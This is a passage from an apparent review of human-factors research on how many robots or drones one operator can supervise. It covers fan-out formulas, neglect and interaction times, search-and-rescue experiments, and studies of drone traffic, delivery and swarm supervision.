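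In the 2007 experiment, the method predicted three robots from the data for two, four and eight robots, and five from the data for six. Only the prediction of five was within the measured range. Crandall and Cummings suspect that the method put the peak at too few robots because it uses average times and performance instead of the full range of values.

The method had an advantage over the time-based formulas because it also predicted the score. The predicted scores followed roughly the same trend as the real ones, and those based on the six-robot data came closest. But the method assumes that operators leave surplus robots alone, so the predicted score stays level after its peak, whereas actual scores seem to have fallen with eight robots.

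### Why neglect time rose with team size

Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time from the moment the operator finished with a robot until the robot reached its goal or the operator came back to it. Operators with only two robots had little else to do, so they micromanaged, changing a robot's goal or route whenever it seemed to behave erratically. Each intervention cut the neglect time short. Operators with larger teams thought more about overall strategy and more often let the robots reach their goals.

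Larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. The published averages don't separate this effect from that of the micromanagement, but neither effect means the robots had become more capable.

The two-robot operators also spent more time on the robots than they needed to. One cycle of interaction, neglect and waiting took about 49 seconds, and the operator spent 36 of them, or 74 percent, on the two robots. With eight robots, the same calculation gives 93 percent. Operators handled the additional robots by interfering less with each one, so being busy 74 percent of the time with two robots did not mean they barely had time for a third.

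*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes another maze experiment, in which a robot's performance peaked when it received a certain share of the operator's time and fell when it received more.

Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, but in the 2007 experiment it fell slightly. People took about 1.7 seconds to decide which robot to help next, whether they had two robots or eight. The labels beside the buttons may have kept this time short by showing which robots needed something.

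Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have helped at each moment. Operators' choices matched these estimates less often as the team grew. Some decline was likely in any case, because if only one answer counts as correct, a random choice is right half the time with two robots and an eighth of the time with eight.

Switching time does not capture this problem. An operator may take 1.7 seconds to choose a robot that could have waited, while another robot carrying an object is still in the maze as time runs out. The choice is as fast as a correct one, but the team may lose a robot because of it.

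People who found cities faster on the map of the United States tended to score higher, and several participants thought this speed determined their performance. The measured capacity of four to six robots therefore depends partly on how quickly people could search the map. Help with finding cities could raise it without any change to the robots.

### Simulating the whole mission

Crandall and Cummings then tried a fifth method, which used the observed behavior to simulate complete missions. The simulation had four parts: what robots did during a visit, what they did when left alone, how long operators took to choose the next robot, and which one they chose. It combined them in a repeating cycle:

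1. The simulated operator takes some time to choose a robot, based on the times that real operators took.
2. The operator picks a robot according to how often people chose robots in similar situations.
3. The chosen robot behaves as robots did during real visits, while the others carry on with what they were doing.
4. After the visit, the robot behaves as robots did when left alone, until the operator returns to it.

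Crandall and Cummings made each prediction by running a discrete-event simulation 10,000 times and averaging the results. The simulation moves from one event to the next, such as the start or end of a visit. It draws on the range of observed behavior instead of an average, so some simulated missions include moments when several robots need help at once.

The simulation reproduced the experiment's general pattern, in which objects and losses both increased with team size. It was most accurate for the team size its data came from. With data from two robots, for example, the predicted number of objects for a two-robot team was within the standard error of the real average. Most predictions were slightly too low for objects and slightly too high for losses.

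Predictions were less accurate for team sizes further from the one measured, especially when the data came from two-robot teams. The simulation assumes that people treat each robot the same way in a large team as in a small one, so with data from two-robot teams, the simulated operator of eight robots behaves like someone controlling two. Crandall and Cummings suggest collecting data at more than one team size, which would show how operators' behavior changes but require a larger study.

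The 64-person study used a more detailed version of the simulation, in which Crandall and colleagues divided a robot's possible situations into 22 states, such as waiting for a goal or carrying an object along a known route. When an operator visits a robot early, the data don't show what the robot would have done next, so they suggest filling in the missing behavior from the robot's own program or from similar cases in the data. This could remove some of the effect of micromanagement from the neglect data, although the simulated operator would still choose robots as people did in the original team.

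Crandall and colleagues first modeled the 16 people who had used the basic software, with a separate model for each team size. The models gave nearly the same number of objects as the experiment, but slightly too many losses with six and eight robots. The researchers point out that reproducing the data used to build a model doesn't show that it can predict anything, so they then tested whether they could change the models to predict the results of three other groups, which had better software.

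One group had a map aid that suggested two possible cities and was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. A separate trial had shown that the aid saved people about five seconds per search, so the researchers shortened the searches in their recorded interactions and reran the simulation. After they corrected for the original models' errors, every prediction fell within the 95 percent confidence interval around the observed average.

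A second group had robots that could choose their own goals if the operator left them idle for 15 seconds. The model predicted the number of objects reasonably well, but it predicted too few losses for small teams, and its prediction for two robots fell outside the confidence interval. People may have lost more because they trusted the robots too much, though the unexpected rise in losses wasn't statistically significant. The simulation couldn't have predicted this change in trust because it was based on the behavior of people who had never worked with these robots.

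The third group had both improvements. For every team size, the model predicted too many objects and too few losses, although only its prediction of the number of objects for four robots fell outside the confidence interval. With 16 people in each group, the intervals are fairly wide, so falling within them is not a very strict test.

Since each team size had its own model, the study tested predictions for new software but not for larger teams. Predicting how people would do with eight robots still required data from teams of eight, so the more detailed simulation didn't show that researchers had solved the earlier problem of extrapolating from two.

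Another approach is to let the simulated operator change with workload. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings link the operator's attention to the share of time they are busy. Such a simulation could make an operator with eight robots behave differently from an operator with two, if the link also holds for the larger team.

### Predicting how people would do with three robots

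In the 2005 test by Crandall and colleagues, the software decided when each of the 13 people in the first group could go back to a robot, so nobody went back early during the measurements of neglect.

The researchers compared two ways of controlling robots in a maze. In one, the operator told a robot what to do at the next junction. In the other, the operator placed a marker in the maze and the robot planned its own route to it. This allowed four designs for a three-robot team, with zero, one, two or three robots using markers and the rest using the junction method. The mazes had three levels of complexity, based on the number of dead ends.

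The researchers used the performance-based method to predict each team's speed as a percentage of the robots' maximum of 30 inches per second. They then predicted how long the team would take to collect nine targets, using this speed and the average distance a robot had to travel. They tested the predictions on 24 other people, although Crandall and colleagues give the number as 23 in their earlier report. Each combination of team design and maze complexity had 9 to 15 sessions.

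The predictions were close in the simplest mazes. In the more complex mazes, where the workload was extremely high, some operators with two or three junction-controlled robots beat the predictions by stationing the robots in separate zones. Three targets were always available, so these operators could choose the ones that needed the least driving.

A parked robot can be useful because it has a shorter trip to a target that appears nearby than a robot on the other side of the maze, and it takes almost none of the operator's time while it waits. The prediction method assumed that each robot did a separate job and could not account for this benefit.

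Where the method failed, it had also predicted that two robots would do as well as three. Crandall and colleagues take this as a sign that it can identify when an operator has too many robots. People with three robots finished faster than predicted, but nobody tested a two-robot team, so the third robot may have helped, or people may have chosen targets so well that two would have been enough.

The prediction method ranked the four team designs in nearly the correct order. In both the predictions and the results, teams generally finished faster when more of their robots used the marker method.

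### Why the errors go in both directions

Fan-out predictions can be too high or too low, depending on the formula and the size of the team the data came from. In the 2007 experiment, all four methods underestimated the measured capacity when they used data from teams of two or four robots. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimated capacity.

The way researchers measure neglect time could explain part of this difference. Olsen and Wood's random runs gave times that were too long for the formula, while observing people with two robots gives times that are too short. If a robot in the 2007 maze could have traveled for 100 seconds without help, the basic formula with an interaction time of 16 seconds would give 100/16 + 1 = 7.3 robots, which is above the measured range. For the same robot and formula, the two-robot data give 2.2, which is below the range.

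Correcting for waiting would lower the estimate of 7.3 toward the measured range, but it would make the estimate of 2.2 even less accurate. Data from a larger team of eight robots don't solve this problem. The basic formula gives 4.3 for that team, which is already within the range of four to six, and adding the measured wait time lowers it to 1.6.

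## Search-and-rescue teams of up to twelve robots

In the object-collection study, teams stopped improving somewhere between four and six robots. The Pittsburgh group that ran the alarm experiments found a higher limit in a simulated search for disaster victims. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) gave people four, eight and twelve robots. Performance improved from four robots to eight, then declined at twelve. The researchers also split the job into driving the robots and watching their cameras, to find out which one limits team size.

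### The search with four, eight and twelve robots

*Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, by Lewis and Sycara, describes a study of 45 paid participants in three groups of 15. Every participant worked with all three team sizes. The setting was a maze-like hall from a 2006 competition for simulated rescue robots, with many rooms, obstacles such as desks and bricks, and victims spread evenly throughout.

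One group of operators did the whole job, directing the robots and searching for victims. They gave each robot a series of waypoints on a map that the robots built with their laser scanners as they moved. As in the alarm experiments, they watched small live pictures from all the cameras and stopped a robot while marking a victim on the map. A mark counted if it was within two meters of the victim.

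The number of victims found peaked sharply at eight robots. The area covered also peaked at eight, but less sharply. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and the marks became less accurate.

The two-meter rule may have favored the larger teams. In an earlier experiment with four robots, people marked an average of 4.5 victims within two meters of their real positions, but only 2.7 within 75 centimeters. Since accuracy declined as teams grew, a stricter rule would probably have lowered the larger teams' victim counts more and could have moved the peak to a smaller team.

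Eight was the best of the three team sizes tested, but if results rise to a single peak and then fall, a peak at six or ten robots would fit the data just as well. Wang and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. The results are also consistent with a peak as low as five, which would agree with the object-collection study.

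*Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had already reported the same rise and fall. The two papers share most of their researchers and describe the full task in nearly the same words, so they may draw on the same sessions. Counting them as two independent findings would be risky.

### More victims in total, fewer per robot

Output per robot fell as the teams grew, even between four and eight robots, when the team's total output was still rising. Suppose four robots find four victims, eight find six and twelve find five. Each robot finds an average of 1 victim in the smallest team, 0.75 in the middle one and 0.42 in the largest. Increasing the team from four robots to eight is still worthwhile because it finds two more victims, but increasing it to twelve means it finds one fewer than it did with eight.

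Output per robot fell as the team grew from four to eight, so eight robots achieved less than twice as much as four. Twelve robots achieved less in total than eight did, so output per robot in the largest team was less than two-thirds of that in the team of eight.

A rescue service with eight robots and one operator should therefore use all eight. With a second operator, it would probably do better to split them into two teams of four, if the teams can search separate areas. Each team should then do about as well as the four-robot team in the experiment.

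The basic fan-out formula can't predict a fall like the one at twelve robots, because it assumes that robots beyond the limit add nothing but do no harm. For the formula to predict a limit of eight, the neglect time would have to be seven times the interaction time, so a robot that needs 15 seconds of attention would have to run for 105 seconds without help. Lewis and Sycara report neither time, so their account gives a measured capacity but doesn't test the formula's prediction.

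### Splitting the job in two

The other two groups each did half of the job:

| Group | Who drove the robots | Who looked for victims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | The operator | The operator | Most victims found with eight robots |
| Exploration | The operator | Nobody | About the same area covered as in the full task |
| Camera search | Robots followed recorded routes | The operator | More victims and lower workload than in the full task |

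The exploration group had to cover as much ground as possible and could ignore victims. The camera-search group could turn the cameras and pause a robot to mark a victim, but couldn't change the robots' routes.

The researchers took these routes from the exploration group, picking one representative set for each team size. These routes included the usual stops at waypoints but gave no clues to where the victims were. In routes from the full task, a robot's pauses would have shown where earlier operators had found victims. A software planner would have left out the stops, so the cameras would probably have covered more ground.

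The researchers compared how performance on each half of the job changed with the number of robots. If one half improved no faster than the full task while the other improved much faster, the half that improved more slowly would be the bottleneck.

Driving the robots was the bottleneck. Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2010) report in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that people who both drove twelve robots and searched their camera feeds found only half as many victims as people who only searched the feeds. The robots covered similar ground in both cases, so the people doing both tasks must have missed many victims who were within view of a camera. The researchers recommend having software drive the robots while people search for victims.

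In *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2009) draw a similar conclusion from the experiment. As the number of robots grew, people ran short of capacity to drive them, but their ability to spot victims suffered less.

The exploration group didn't cover more ground, even though they had no victims to mark and Lewis and Sycara had expected them to get slightly further. A likely explanation is that people doing the full task put driving first and searched the pictures with whatever attention was left. Driving would then be the bottleneck, even though the harm showed up in the number of victims found. The robots' speed can't explain the result, because twelve robots could have covered more ground than eight if someone had kept them moving.

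The comparison's one weak point is that everyone in the camera-search group followed the same routes for a given team size, so a route with unusually good views would have helped all 15 people. That could change the size of the gap at twelve robots, but it is unlikely to explain a twofold difference if the routes were as typical as the researchers intended.

### Stored pictures instead of live video

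Another possible explanation for the decline at twelve robots is that nobody can watch twelve live pictures at once. When the researchers first saw the decline, they thought stored pictures might help. *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot search* (2008) describes how a robot takes a panorama at the end of its route and the operator looks through it when there is time, so the operator can't miss a victim by being busy with another robot.

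The group then compared panoramas with live video for teams of four, eight and twelve robots. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (2009) reports that people found victims equally well with both displays but marked the victims' positions more accurately with live video.

Panoramas didn't help the largest teams most, as they should have if the need to watch live pictures had caused the decline at twelve robots. This gives some support to the view that driving was the bottleneck, because people had to drive the robots with both displays. However, panoramas also had drawbacks that could have hidden a benefit. Brooks, Scerri and colleagues point out in *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams* that operators had to tell the robots where to take panoramas, and that the display discarded everything the cameras saw in between.

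### Letting software do the driving

The next step was to automate the driving for people who were doing the whole job. Lewis and Sycara describe an experiment with 60 pairs of operators, each pair in charge of 24 robots. Half of the pairs planned the robots' routes themselves, and the other half had software plan them. The pairs with the software found more victims and marked them more accurately, although the robots covered about the same area in both groups.

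People using the planner correctly marked victims sooner after the victims appeared on camera, probably because they spent more time watching the pictures. But once they had selected the robot, they took longer to mark the victim than people who had planned the routes by hand. Lewis and Sycara suggest that people who planned by hand had a better idea of where each robot was. Automation therefore made switching to a robot slower, though in this case watching the pictures more saved more time than the slower switching added.

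A route planner may not make the job feel easier. *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning* (2010) again found significantly better performance with automatic routes, but no significant drop in workload. Operators may have used the attention they saved to search more carefully.

The pairs also differed in how they divided the robots. In some, each operator had 12, while in others the two shared all 24 and whoever was free took the next job. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), among people who set the waypoints themselves, those with their own robots searched a larger area but found no more victims than those who shared. Sharing could shorten queues, since a robot can get help from either person, but it brought no overall advantage here.

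In these experiments, people did better with 12 robots when software planned the routes. But there were always 12 robots per operator, so the results don't show how far automatic driving raises the limit. Researchers would have to vary the team size again to find out whether the peak moves from 8 to 12 or 20.

### When the cameras become the limit

Brooks and colleagues tested 30 people who each controlled 12 robots with automatic route planning. The arena covered 5,026 square meters and contained 100 victims, too much for anyone to finish in a 15-minute session, which avoided task saturation. With live video, people found an average of 9.03 victims and missed another 8.67 who had appeared on a camera, so they marked about half of the victims in view even though they didn't have to plan routes.

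The researchers then replaced the live pictures with a queue of still images. Software ranked the images by how much new ground they showed and how likely they were to contain a victim, using cues such as the color of clothing. After 15 minutes of exploration, the top ten images covered 70 percent of the area the robots had seen, and the top hundred covered 90 percent.

People with the image queue found about as many victims as those with live video (8.73) but missed fewer (7.17 on average). They steered robots by hand less than once per session, compared with 16 times with live video. With live video, people sometimes had to stop and steer a robot just to determine a victim's position. An image queue saves this interaction time without changing how the robots drive.

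The queue worked less well when the software drew boxes around possible victims. People who saw the boxes reported a higher workload and made 53 percent more false marks than people who used the queue without them. They had to check every box, including false alarms that the researchers had added because their detector was unrealistically accurate on simulated pictures.

A camera can have a much shorter neglect time than the robot carrying it. The office robot can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new route, but an operator who looks away that long may miss several rooms. Suppose the robot passes a new room every 40 seconds and the operator needs five seconds to look into each one. That adds 15 seconds of looking to the 30 seconds of route planning in each 150-second round, so one person can handle three robots instead of five. If software planned the routes and the robots never stopped,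 each would need 15 seconds of attention in every 120, and one person could watch eight. Even the estimate of eight assumes that no two robots reach a room at the same moment.

The group's earlier work with small teams fits this explanation. In Wang, Lewis and Scerri's *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, 14 people searched for victims with three robots, once with automatic exploration and once without. Those who switched between robots more often found more victims, and the number of switches accounted for nearly half of the variation between people. Switching takes time, but when the cameras are live it also lets the operator see more rooms. Lewis and Sycara report that the link between switching and finding victims disappeared when people used stored panoramas, as one would expect if they no longer had to spot each victim as the robot drove by.

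The three-robot experiment also gives a hint that unnecessary control reduces the number of victims found. People who gave a moderate number of driving commands found more victims than those who gave very few or very many. Six of the 14 participants said they trusted the automatic exploration and changed the robots' plans only when they had time to spare. These six found more victims than the rest, but they also reported greater skill with the controls, so trust may not have been the reason.

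### Other ground-robot teams

The improvement from four robots to eight doesn't hold for every task. In another simulation with ground robots, people detected significantly fewer targets with eight robots than with four, and their workload was higher. People with better spatial ability detected more targets, and those who were better at controlling their attention reported a lower workload. A group's average capacity may therefore be too high for some of its members.

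Twenty people did two bomb-disposal tasks, one with six robots and one with nine, using a display that showed where the other robots were relative to the selected one. Both their workload and their situation awareness were higher with nine robots, so higher workload doesn't always mean that people lose track of what is going on. However, greater awareness doesn't necessarily mean greater output, and two team sizes are too few to locate a peak.

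Neither study reports the neglect and interaction times needed for a prediction, so both provide evidence about the effects of team size but do not test the fan-out formula. Lewis and colleagues note that earlier studies found that operators could manage from 3 to 12 robots, depending on the task and on how much the robots could do by themselves.

There is less evidence from real robots. In the 16 search-and-rescue missions of *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, one operator thought that more robots wouldn't help on a course of that size and might complicate things, but said that a larger course with more branches would suit a larger team. The first comment mixes task saturation with overload. An interview can't separate the two, so researchers would need to test teams of different sizes on both a small and a large course.

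Real missions can also involve people besides the operator. One operator mentioned leaving some of the worry about the robots to the safety operators on site. If the safety operators prevent accidents that the operator would otherwise have to watch for, the number of robots per operator is higher than one person could manage alone.

Much larger numbers come from swarms. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots in urban environments, as part of an American military research program. In a swarm, a single command can direct many robots, so this result is consistent with a peak near eight for robots that people steer one at a time. If each 30-second visit sent out a group of ten office robots instead of one, and each group could work alone for 120 seconds,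 an operator who could handle five robots could handle five groups, or 50 robots, but would still have 50 cameras to watch.

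## Drone missions with different numbers of aircraft

Unlike the four-drone strike simulation, other drone studies varied the number of aircraft per operator. Pilots in some studies found five aircraft hard work, while in others one person supervised 76 aircraft, or more than 100, with few signs of overload. Comparing these counts requires knowing how much the aircraft did without the operator and what the researchers counted as failure.

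### One, three or five aircraft in busy airspace

A large drone has nobody on board to look out for other traffic, so its pilot on the ground relies on a display that warns of conflicts and shows safe headings and altitudes. The first American standards for these displays were written for one aircraft per pilot. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues report a NASA simulation that tested the display with pilots controlling more than one aircraft. The abstract gives the number of drone pilots as 16, but the method section gives 15, which fits the statistics.

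Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, with one, three and five aircraft, in an order that varied between pilots. Six times per session, another aircraft would have come too close if the pilot had done nothing. Between these conflicts, the pilots sent their aircraft to places marked on a map, where each had to circle for four or five minutes. Twice per session, they also had to search for something with a camera that only one aircraft carried.

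The aircraft did little by themselves. The pilot chose each destination, set up the circling pattern, started a stopwatch and had to notice when the time was up. The pilot also chose and entered every maneuver to avoid traffic.

| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from traffic alert to first maneuver | 12.1 s | 15.0 s | 15.2 s |
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
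| Time off course after a maneuver | 45.9 s | 60.3 s | 70.1 s |
| Unnecessary circling per mission | 16.1 s | 76.0 s | 213.6 s |
| Missions completed per session | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

The slower responses with three and five aircraft came mainly from alerts that arrived in pairs, which never happened with a single aircraft. When alerts came one at a time, the number of aircraft made no significant difference to response time. When two came together, pilots usually dealt first with the aircraft already selected on their display, and the other waited about 30 seconds. Some of that delay was queue wait, but sometimes the pilot didn't notice the second conflict until a more urgent alert sounded.

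Pilots kept the required separation from other traffic in 99 percent of conflicts. Only one of the three failures came from a late response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic but then turned back too soon.

Pilots lost time on tasks that had no alarm. They got no signal when a conflict ended or when an aircraft had circled long enough, and they were slow to act in both cases. The average unnecessary circling per mission, multiplied by the number of missions, comes to roughly 45 minutes per session with five aircraft. That is 23 percent of their combined flying time, compared with about 10 percent for three aircraft and 2 percent for one. This is wait time, but the averages don't separate queue wait from awareness wait.

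Even so, the larger teams completed more missions. Going from one aircraft to three added 3.2 missions per extra aircraft, and going from three to five added 1.7. The first figure is probably inflated, because a pilot with one aircraft had to use it for all six conflicts and both camera searches.

Monk and colleagues didn't calculate a capacity in advance, and the capacity they observed depends on the criterion. The number of missions was still rising at five aircraft, and the aircraft were still well separated, so by those measures one pilot could handle at least five. But the pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage, and they consistently described five as demanding. If a customer wanted every aircraft to move on within 30 seconds of finishing a mission, even three would be too many, because the average delay with three was 76 seconds.

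### Whether radio calls take longer with more aircraft

Recordings of pilots talking to air traffic controllers allow a partial check of the formula's assumption that interaction time stays the same in larger teams. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler used an experiment in which 12 pilots managed 4 or 12 simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay. They timed each call from when the pilot pressed the talk button until the exchange ended.

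The average radio call took 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. Calls in the NASA traffic simulation also became slightly shorter, from 8.6 seconds with one aircraft to 8.2 with three and 7.9 with five. Saephan and Sadler report no significance test for either trend. If an air taxi could go 120 seconds without attention and needed only the radio call, the basic formula would give 9.2 aircraft for a 14.6-second call and 9.8 for a 13.6-second call. Assuming constant interaction time therefore causes little error here, as in the object-collection study, where interaction time also fell slightly.

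However, a radio call is only part of an interaction. Timing began after the pilot had noticed that an aircraft needed clearance and found the right controller's frequency, and these steps could take longer with twelve aircraft. Each call also included the controller's reply, which the pilot couldn't shorten. Even if the length of each call stays the same, more calls take more time in total. With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale.

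### Five, ten or fifteen inspection drones

The FleetScape experiment shows the same pattern as NASA's mission counts, but with larger fleets. Xu and colleagues had pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones on inspection flights. Pilots typically changed the drones' routes near the start of the mission and had to cope with disruptions to satellite navigation.

Each drone covered an average of 39.6 waypoints in the fleet of 5, 38.2 in the fleet of 10 and 32.1 in the fleet of 15. The fleets therefore covered 198, 382 and about 482 waypoints in total. Going from 5 to 10 drones added 184 waypoints, and going from 10 to 15 added about 100.

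Total output did not plateau up to 15 drones. Output per drone was 4 percent lower with 10 drones than in the smallest fleet, and 19 percent lower with 15. An operator who wanted output per drone to stay within 10 percent of the smallest fleet's would therefore stop at 10. These figures measure what the fleets achieved and don't test a fan-out formula.

### Delivery drones that fly themselves

The drone-delivery company Wing uses aircraft that need much less from their pilots. Software assigns the orders, and the drones take off, deliver and return without help. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator experiment in which Oregon State University and Wing tested how many of these drones a pilot could supervise. The pilot couldn't steer the drones, and the only command in the experiment was to pause the system, which stopped new departures.

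Six of Wing's pilots provided usable data. Each did two one-hour sessions. The first averaged either 27 drones in the air from 10 launch sites or 31 from 24 sites, and the second averaged 76 from 24 sites. In every session, a crewed aircraft entered the area, then two more, and finally the weather became bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause deliveries.

The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements, voice and other signals. On their scale of 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more is overload. Average workload was 28.5 and 29.4 with the smaller fleets and 29.2 with the large one. Pilots used their displays less with more drones, averaging 206 mouse clicks and other actions per session instead of 263. They answered 96 percent of questions about the situation correctly with the large fleet and 93 percent with the smaller ones.

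Eye tracking helps explain why the number of drones mattered so little. With 76 drones in the air, pilots looked at the display of crewed aircraft almost three times as often as at the display of their own fleet. Their main job was to decide whether other traffic required a pause, and crewed traffic didn't increase with the size of the fleet.

The researchers had expected the number of drones to have little effect, but their workload model gave very different figures. It assumed that the work of monitoring n drones grows as

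w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload from one drone and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, going from 29 drones to 76 raises monitoring workload by 18 percent, whereas a model that added the same amount for every drone would raise it by 160 percent. Even with the gentler curve, the model predicted average workloads of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, far above the overload threshold.

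A designer relying on that model would have concluded that 29 drones were already too many. The model predicted workload rather than fan-out, and the researchers ran it with the average number of drones from the actual sessions, so this wasn't strictly an advance prediction. Still, it is another case in which a model underestimated what people could do.

The executive summary says the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That claim is too strong, because the study had only six pilots and all of them worked with the large fleet second. Their workload tended to fall as they got used to the experiment, which could have hidden an increase caused by the extra drones.

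The clearest lapses occurred with the smaller fleets. About two minutes after the weather notice changed, when pilots should already have paused deliveries, four of the six answered a question wrongly, and three were still wrong several minutes later. They did better in the second session, probably because they had learned to expect the change. The number of drones doesn't explain these lapses, but it affects how much harm they can cause. Missing a storm warning leaves 76 drones in bad weather with the larger fleet, compared with 29 with the smaller one, and a workload score doesn't show that difference.

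Too little work may also hurt performance. Saephan and Sadler cite a study of missile retargeting by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) for the claim that operators do worse when they are busy less than 40 percent of the time. The delivery pilots' estimated workload occasionally dropped into the range that the researchers call underload.

A second phase was meant to vary the size of the delivery area, the density of the drones and the geography, but Oregon State and Wing don't appear to have published its results. Adams and Sanchez led another simulation, in which certified pilots each supervised four large aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. According to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), the pilots could supervise all four in complex situations, but their performance deteriorated when they had to avoid other aircraft, and was worst when two arrived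 at once from distant places.

The wildfire aircraft also flew autonomously, but the pilots had more to do for each one. They ordered takeoffs, acknowledged instructions by radio and changed flight paths to avoid collisions. An instruction could come while the pilot was rerouting another aircraft. The study tested whether one person could safely supervise four aircraft, so it doesn't show whether three would have been easier or whether six would have been possible.

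### Watching for a missing drone

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments, with a total of 34 people, in which the only job was watching. Participants saw seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to say which of four colors it had been. Naming the wrong color counted as failure. The drones needed no help, and the researchers didn't try to predict a limit on the number of drones.

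The study mainly examined what happens when the number of drones changes. After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, possibly because the effort of watching the larger group carried over. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell after an increase of eight and rose after a decrease of eight.

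In experiments that look for a plateau, if researchers always add aircraft in small steps, people may find each new size easier than they would have without the gradual build-up. NASA varied the order of its sessions, which guards against this. But it isn't clear that an effect between seven-second clips would last through a 40-minute mission. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could often report a missing drone automatically.

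### A hundred vehicles in a mock town

The largest counts come from OFFSET, a program run by the American military research agency DARPA. Its teams sent mixed groups of small ground robots and drones into mock towns to gather information and secure targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes from the final exercise in November 2021 that one person can.

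Two trained commanders took turns controlling their team's swarm with a virtual-reality headset. A commander could order a survey of a building's exterior, for example, and software would pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could arrange for others to replace them. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

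The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from sensors and a model of visual workload. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent were in the overload range, but the commanders still completed their missions. ZME Science reports that overload often came when a commander had to create new tactics or reconsider who should do what, and had less to do with the number of vehicles.

The exercise tested whether one person could command a swarm of this size, not whether a formula had predicted the right limit. Success with 100 vehicles doesn't show at what number performance would start to fall. Earlier exercises used fewer vehicles, but the types of vehicle also changed, so comparing the exercises wouldn't isolate the effect of number. With only two commanders, the exercise also provides little evidence of how people differ.

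Before the mission, the team wrote detailed plans and tested them in a simulator, so a commander could start a whole sequence of actions at once. Such a swarm needs little attention during the mission partly because people have already spent time on it, much as the factory robot runs for months after a day of setup.

The number of vehicles per person also depends on who is counted. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, divided the work among five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not directly command the vehicles. With one person in each role, a swarm of 100 would have 20 vehicles per person.

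### What counted as doing well

The studies set different standards, and those standards fit the different jobs people had.

| Study | Aircraft or vehicles | The person's job | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 1, 3, 5 | Choosing routes and avoiding traffic | Safe separation and missions completed | Separation stayed good, but delays grew |
| Xu and colleagues | 5, 10, 15 | Changing routes and handling disruptions | Waypoints covered | Total rose, but output per drone fell |
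| Adams and colleagues, delivery | About 29, 76 | Watching traffic and weather | Workload, attention and awareness | No clear decline with more drones |
| Oregon State University, wildfire | 4 | Giving commands, using the radio and avoiding traffic | Workload, attention and awareness | Performance fell when aircraft intruded |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 | Spotting a missing drone | Correct color | Accuracy fell after large increases |
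| Adams and colleagues, swarm | About 100 | Choosing tactics | Workload and mission success | Brief overload, missions completed |

One study's measure of performance can be misleading in another. NASA's pilots lost the most time when an aircraft had finished one mission and was waiting for the next. Wing's software sent the drones on, so its pilots couldn't lose time this way. If the Wing study had measured only how long aircraft sat idle, the delivery system would have looked almost perfect even when its pilots missed the weather warning.

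A workload score shows whether a person is close to having too much to do, but it can be just as incomplete, because someone with a low score may still overlook the one event that requires action. NASA's researchers asked pilots about workload but report no scores, so nobody can compare the workload of controlling five aircraft with the scores in the delivery study.

### Why five and a hundred can both be right

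Suppose a pilot spends 20 minutes of every hour watching traffic and weather, however many aircraft are in the air. That leaves 40 minutes for the aircraft. The same pilot can then handle five aircraft if each needs eight minutes of attention per hour, or 100 if each needs 24 seconds.

Each additional aircraft gave NASA's pilots more work, because it needed its own destinations, stopwatch and route changes. Wing's pilots had almost no work that grew with the fleet, and their only command applied to every drone. The swarm commanders were in between, since they could direct a whole group at once.

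Saephan and Sadler mention a NASA working group's suggestion that workload depends on how many exceptions require a person to step in, not on the number of aircraft. The number of exceptions rises with the number of aircraft if each aircraft has its own problems, but not when a single storm or intruding aircraft requires one decision about the whole fleet.

More automation raises the count only if it takes over the work that was taking up the operator's time. Monk and colleagues cite research by Dixon, Wickens and Chang in which automation let one operator fully control a single drone for the tasks it covered, but not for others. In the NASA simulation, software that ended each circling pattern on time and sent the aircraft on would have removed the largest delay. Automatic collision avoidance would have raised the mission count less, though most of the pilots said they would accept it for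 urgent threats.

The high counts also assume that the aircraft won't all need individual help at once. If a storm closes the landing sites and the pilot needs two minutes to find a new one for each drone, redirecting 100 drones will take more than three hours, compared with ten minutes for five.

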